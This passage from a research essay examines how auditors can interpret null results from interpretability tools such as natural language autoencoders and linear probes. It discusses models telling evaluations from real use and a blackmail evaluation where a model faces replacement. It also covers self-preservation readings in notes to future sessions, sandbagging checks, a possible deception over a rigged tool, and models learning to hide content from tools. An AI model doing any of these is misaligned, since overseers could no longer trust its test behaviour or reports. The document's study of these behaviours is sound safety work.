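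The same paper proves that no efficient method can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. This proof can't explain the experiment, where a simple check for questions about weight would predict the insults. Haralambiev also conjectures, but does not prove, that the result extends from a model that outsiders can only query to one whose weights they can inspect.

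If a model was trained against a particular tool, the tool's success on known content in other models doesn't justify trusting its null results on that model, because the model may have learned to hide content from the tool.

### Testing a tool when nobody can check the answer

For some content, such as whether a model takes a conversation for a test, researchers can't build a control with a known answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in one UK AI Security Institute evaluation, the model mentioned the possibility of a test only 9.8% of the time. But when asked directly, it could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies in 95% of pairs. The institute therefore can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests predicts good behaviour in real use.

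Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on this problem without knowing the right answer for any transcript. They changed conditions that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to suspect a test, then checked whether the readings followed. For each transcript, they described the hidden states at 50 random tokens of the response. The transcript counted as aware if a grader found a suspicion of testing in any of the 50 descriptions. They made three comparisons:

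- Evaluations and real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering. They added or subtracted a vector for being tested while the model was running. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the share of aware transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share.
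- Realistic rewrites. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The share fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results suggest that the readings are probably related to awareness, but an insensitive tool could produce the same results. Suppose a tool detects 15% of aware transcripts and gives a false alarm on 4% of the others. If a change in conditions raises the true share of aware transcripts from 20% to 80%, the share with positive readings rises from 6% to 13%. That share doubles, as predicted, even though the tool misses 85% of the aware transcripts. A null on a single transcript would lower a 50% prior probability of awareness only to 47%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the readings and the model's suspicion move in the same direction, and they recommend using the readings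 to compare conditions.

The tool did badly on a part of the experiment where the answer was partly known. In one evaluation, the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. It sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, which gives the auditor independent evidence of awareness. Yet the tool's readings showed awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. The choice of tokens explains some of this gap. If the written suspicion takes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens all miss it 61% of the time. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. This looks like a failed positive control at those positions, so a null at similar positions elsewhere deserves little weight.

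Two of the comparisons also changed the text. A verbalizer that recovers a prompt from the hidden states could recognise a typical exam question and infer that it was a test, even if the model had not. Steering leaves the original prompt unchanged, but it has the same weakness as a spike-in test, because a natural suspicion may take a different form from the one that steering adds.

### Which controls accompany the nulls in system cards?

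Some system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include readings of hidden states. For the Claude Opus 5 system card, an investigator model used a natural language autoencoder to examine transcripts that monitoring had marked as concerning. In one task, Opus 5 could leave notes for its future sessions. While Opus 5 wrote these notes, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned "self-preservation". But Anthropic points out that the descriptions were consistently in the third person and did not express "a first-person desire to survive", and it doesn't regard the behaviour as concerning in itself.

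The lack of first-person wording is a null result, and the card's account of it includes no positive control, so readers can't tell how the autoencoder would describe such a desire if the model had one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders kept much of the style of the summaries they were first trained on. If Anthropic trained this one in the same way, the third-person wording may come from the tool. A reading from an expense-auditing task in the same card is slight evidence against this explanation, since it included "maybe the grader is lenient", which doesn't sound like a summary.

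A matched control would have the model play a character who openly wants to survive, and check whether the descriptions switch to the first person while it writes its notes. The control should use the released model, because the readings in the card came from an earlier snapshot and can't rule out anything that later training added.

The card also reports no signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that would have affected the dangerous-capability results. That null result came from a review of 850 transcripts, not from hidden states, so controls for the autoencoder are not evidence for or against it.

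An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release produced a better-supported null. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

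Several other results make this reading more plausible. The descriptions at the answer token show that the autoencoder can express the concept of deception. It also detected a plan in a different experiment, where its descriptions at the end of a poem's first line already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, supported an innocent explanation of the 491. The model had worked out the answer while reading the problem, and relied on its own answer more than on the tool's result.

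None of these results shows that the autoencoder can detect a plan to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a model may represent a past deception very differently from an intention to deceive, so success at the answer token doesn't establish the autoencoder's sensitivity at the earlier ones. The case study doesn't describe a matched control, which would instruct the model to misreport the tool's result and then use the autoencoder to describe the same earlier tokens.

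The autoencoder may also have added little to the innocent explanation. When Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing its cause, each model's first guess was right in all ten attempts. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with someone who has only read the transcript. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the hidden states.

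### A worked protocol

In a hypothetical audit, a language model reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The employer removes dates of birth, but other clues to age remain. The auditor knows the applicants' true ages and has equal numbers of applications from people over and under 50. A linear probe for age group on the hidden states just before the recommendation seems to find nothing.

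1. State the claim and the margin before looking at the scores. The auditor's claim concerns layer 20 and the last token before the recommendation. It is that a linear probe recovers less than 15% of what the application reveals about age group beyond simple cues.

2. Match the controls to the claim. The auditor lists 60 other facts that applications imply without stating, such as whether someone has managed a team. For each fact, the auditor copies the layer-20 state between applications that differ only in that fact, and keeps the 40 facts for which this changes the recommendation. These facts are in the right kind of text and at the right layer and token, but they may be stronger than age because the auditor chose them by their effect.

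3. Set the floor and the ceiling. Length and layout alone predict the age group with 54% accuracy, and the best classifier on the full text reaches 80%. The headroom is 26 points, so a probe has to reach 58% to count as a find. On 1,000 new applications, it scores 54%. Allowing for errors in all three scores, the 95% upper limit is 13% of the headroom, which is inside the margin.

4. Spike in the content. The auditor builds an age vector from unrelated texts and checks that it changes how the model describes people. They add it to the saved states of a random half of the applications and train a new probe to tell the halves apart. The new probe is necessary because a probe that found nothing points in an arbitrary direction. Over many random halves, new probes reach 58% accuracy 95% of the time at a strength of 0.05. In texts that state an age openly, the natural strength is about 0.15. Implied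 control facts are about half as strong as stated ones, so implied age should be at 0.07 or 0.08, which is above the limit of detection.

5. Estimate the sensitivity. The probe finds 38 of the 40 control facts, which gives a sensitivity of 95% and a lower bound of 85%. It also reports a find for 2 of 40 sets of shuffled labels, so its specificity is 95%. A null then lowers a 50% prior to 5%, or to 14% at the lower bound. But the auditor is only 80% sure that age resembles the control facts, and assumes that the probe would otherwise find it no more often than it gives false alarms. This raises the 5% to 19%.

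6. Try a second tool that could succeed where the first fails. A nonlinear probe finds one of the two control facts that the linear probe missed, but it doesn't find age either. Together, the probes find 39 of the 40 facts and give 3 false alarms in 40. The chance that age is present drops only from 19% to 18%, because most of the doubt concerns the match. If the nonlinear probe makes the auditor 90% sure of the match, since age can now differ more in form without escaping both probes, the chance falls to 11%.

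7. Intervene on the model. The auditor copies the layer-20 state between applications that differ only in their clues to age. The recommendation score changes by 0.004, which is below the minimum detectable effect of 0.02. The same patch changes it by 0.09 on average for the control facts. However, copying the states of the clue words themselves at layer 8 changes the score by 0.05. The clues therefore do affect the recommendation, probably because later layers read them from other tokens.

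8. Report a bounded conclusion. The auditor writes that, at layer 20 and the last token before the recommendation, a linear probe recovered at most 13% of the available information about age group. Two kinds of probe together found 39 of 40 comparable facts but not age, which leaves a chance of 11% to 18% that the age group is there, depending on how closely it resembles those facts. The auditor adds that clues to age influence the recommendation by another route, so the employer can't use the null to claim that the model ignores age.
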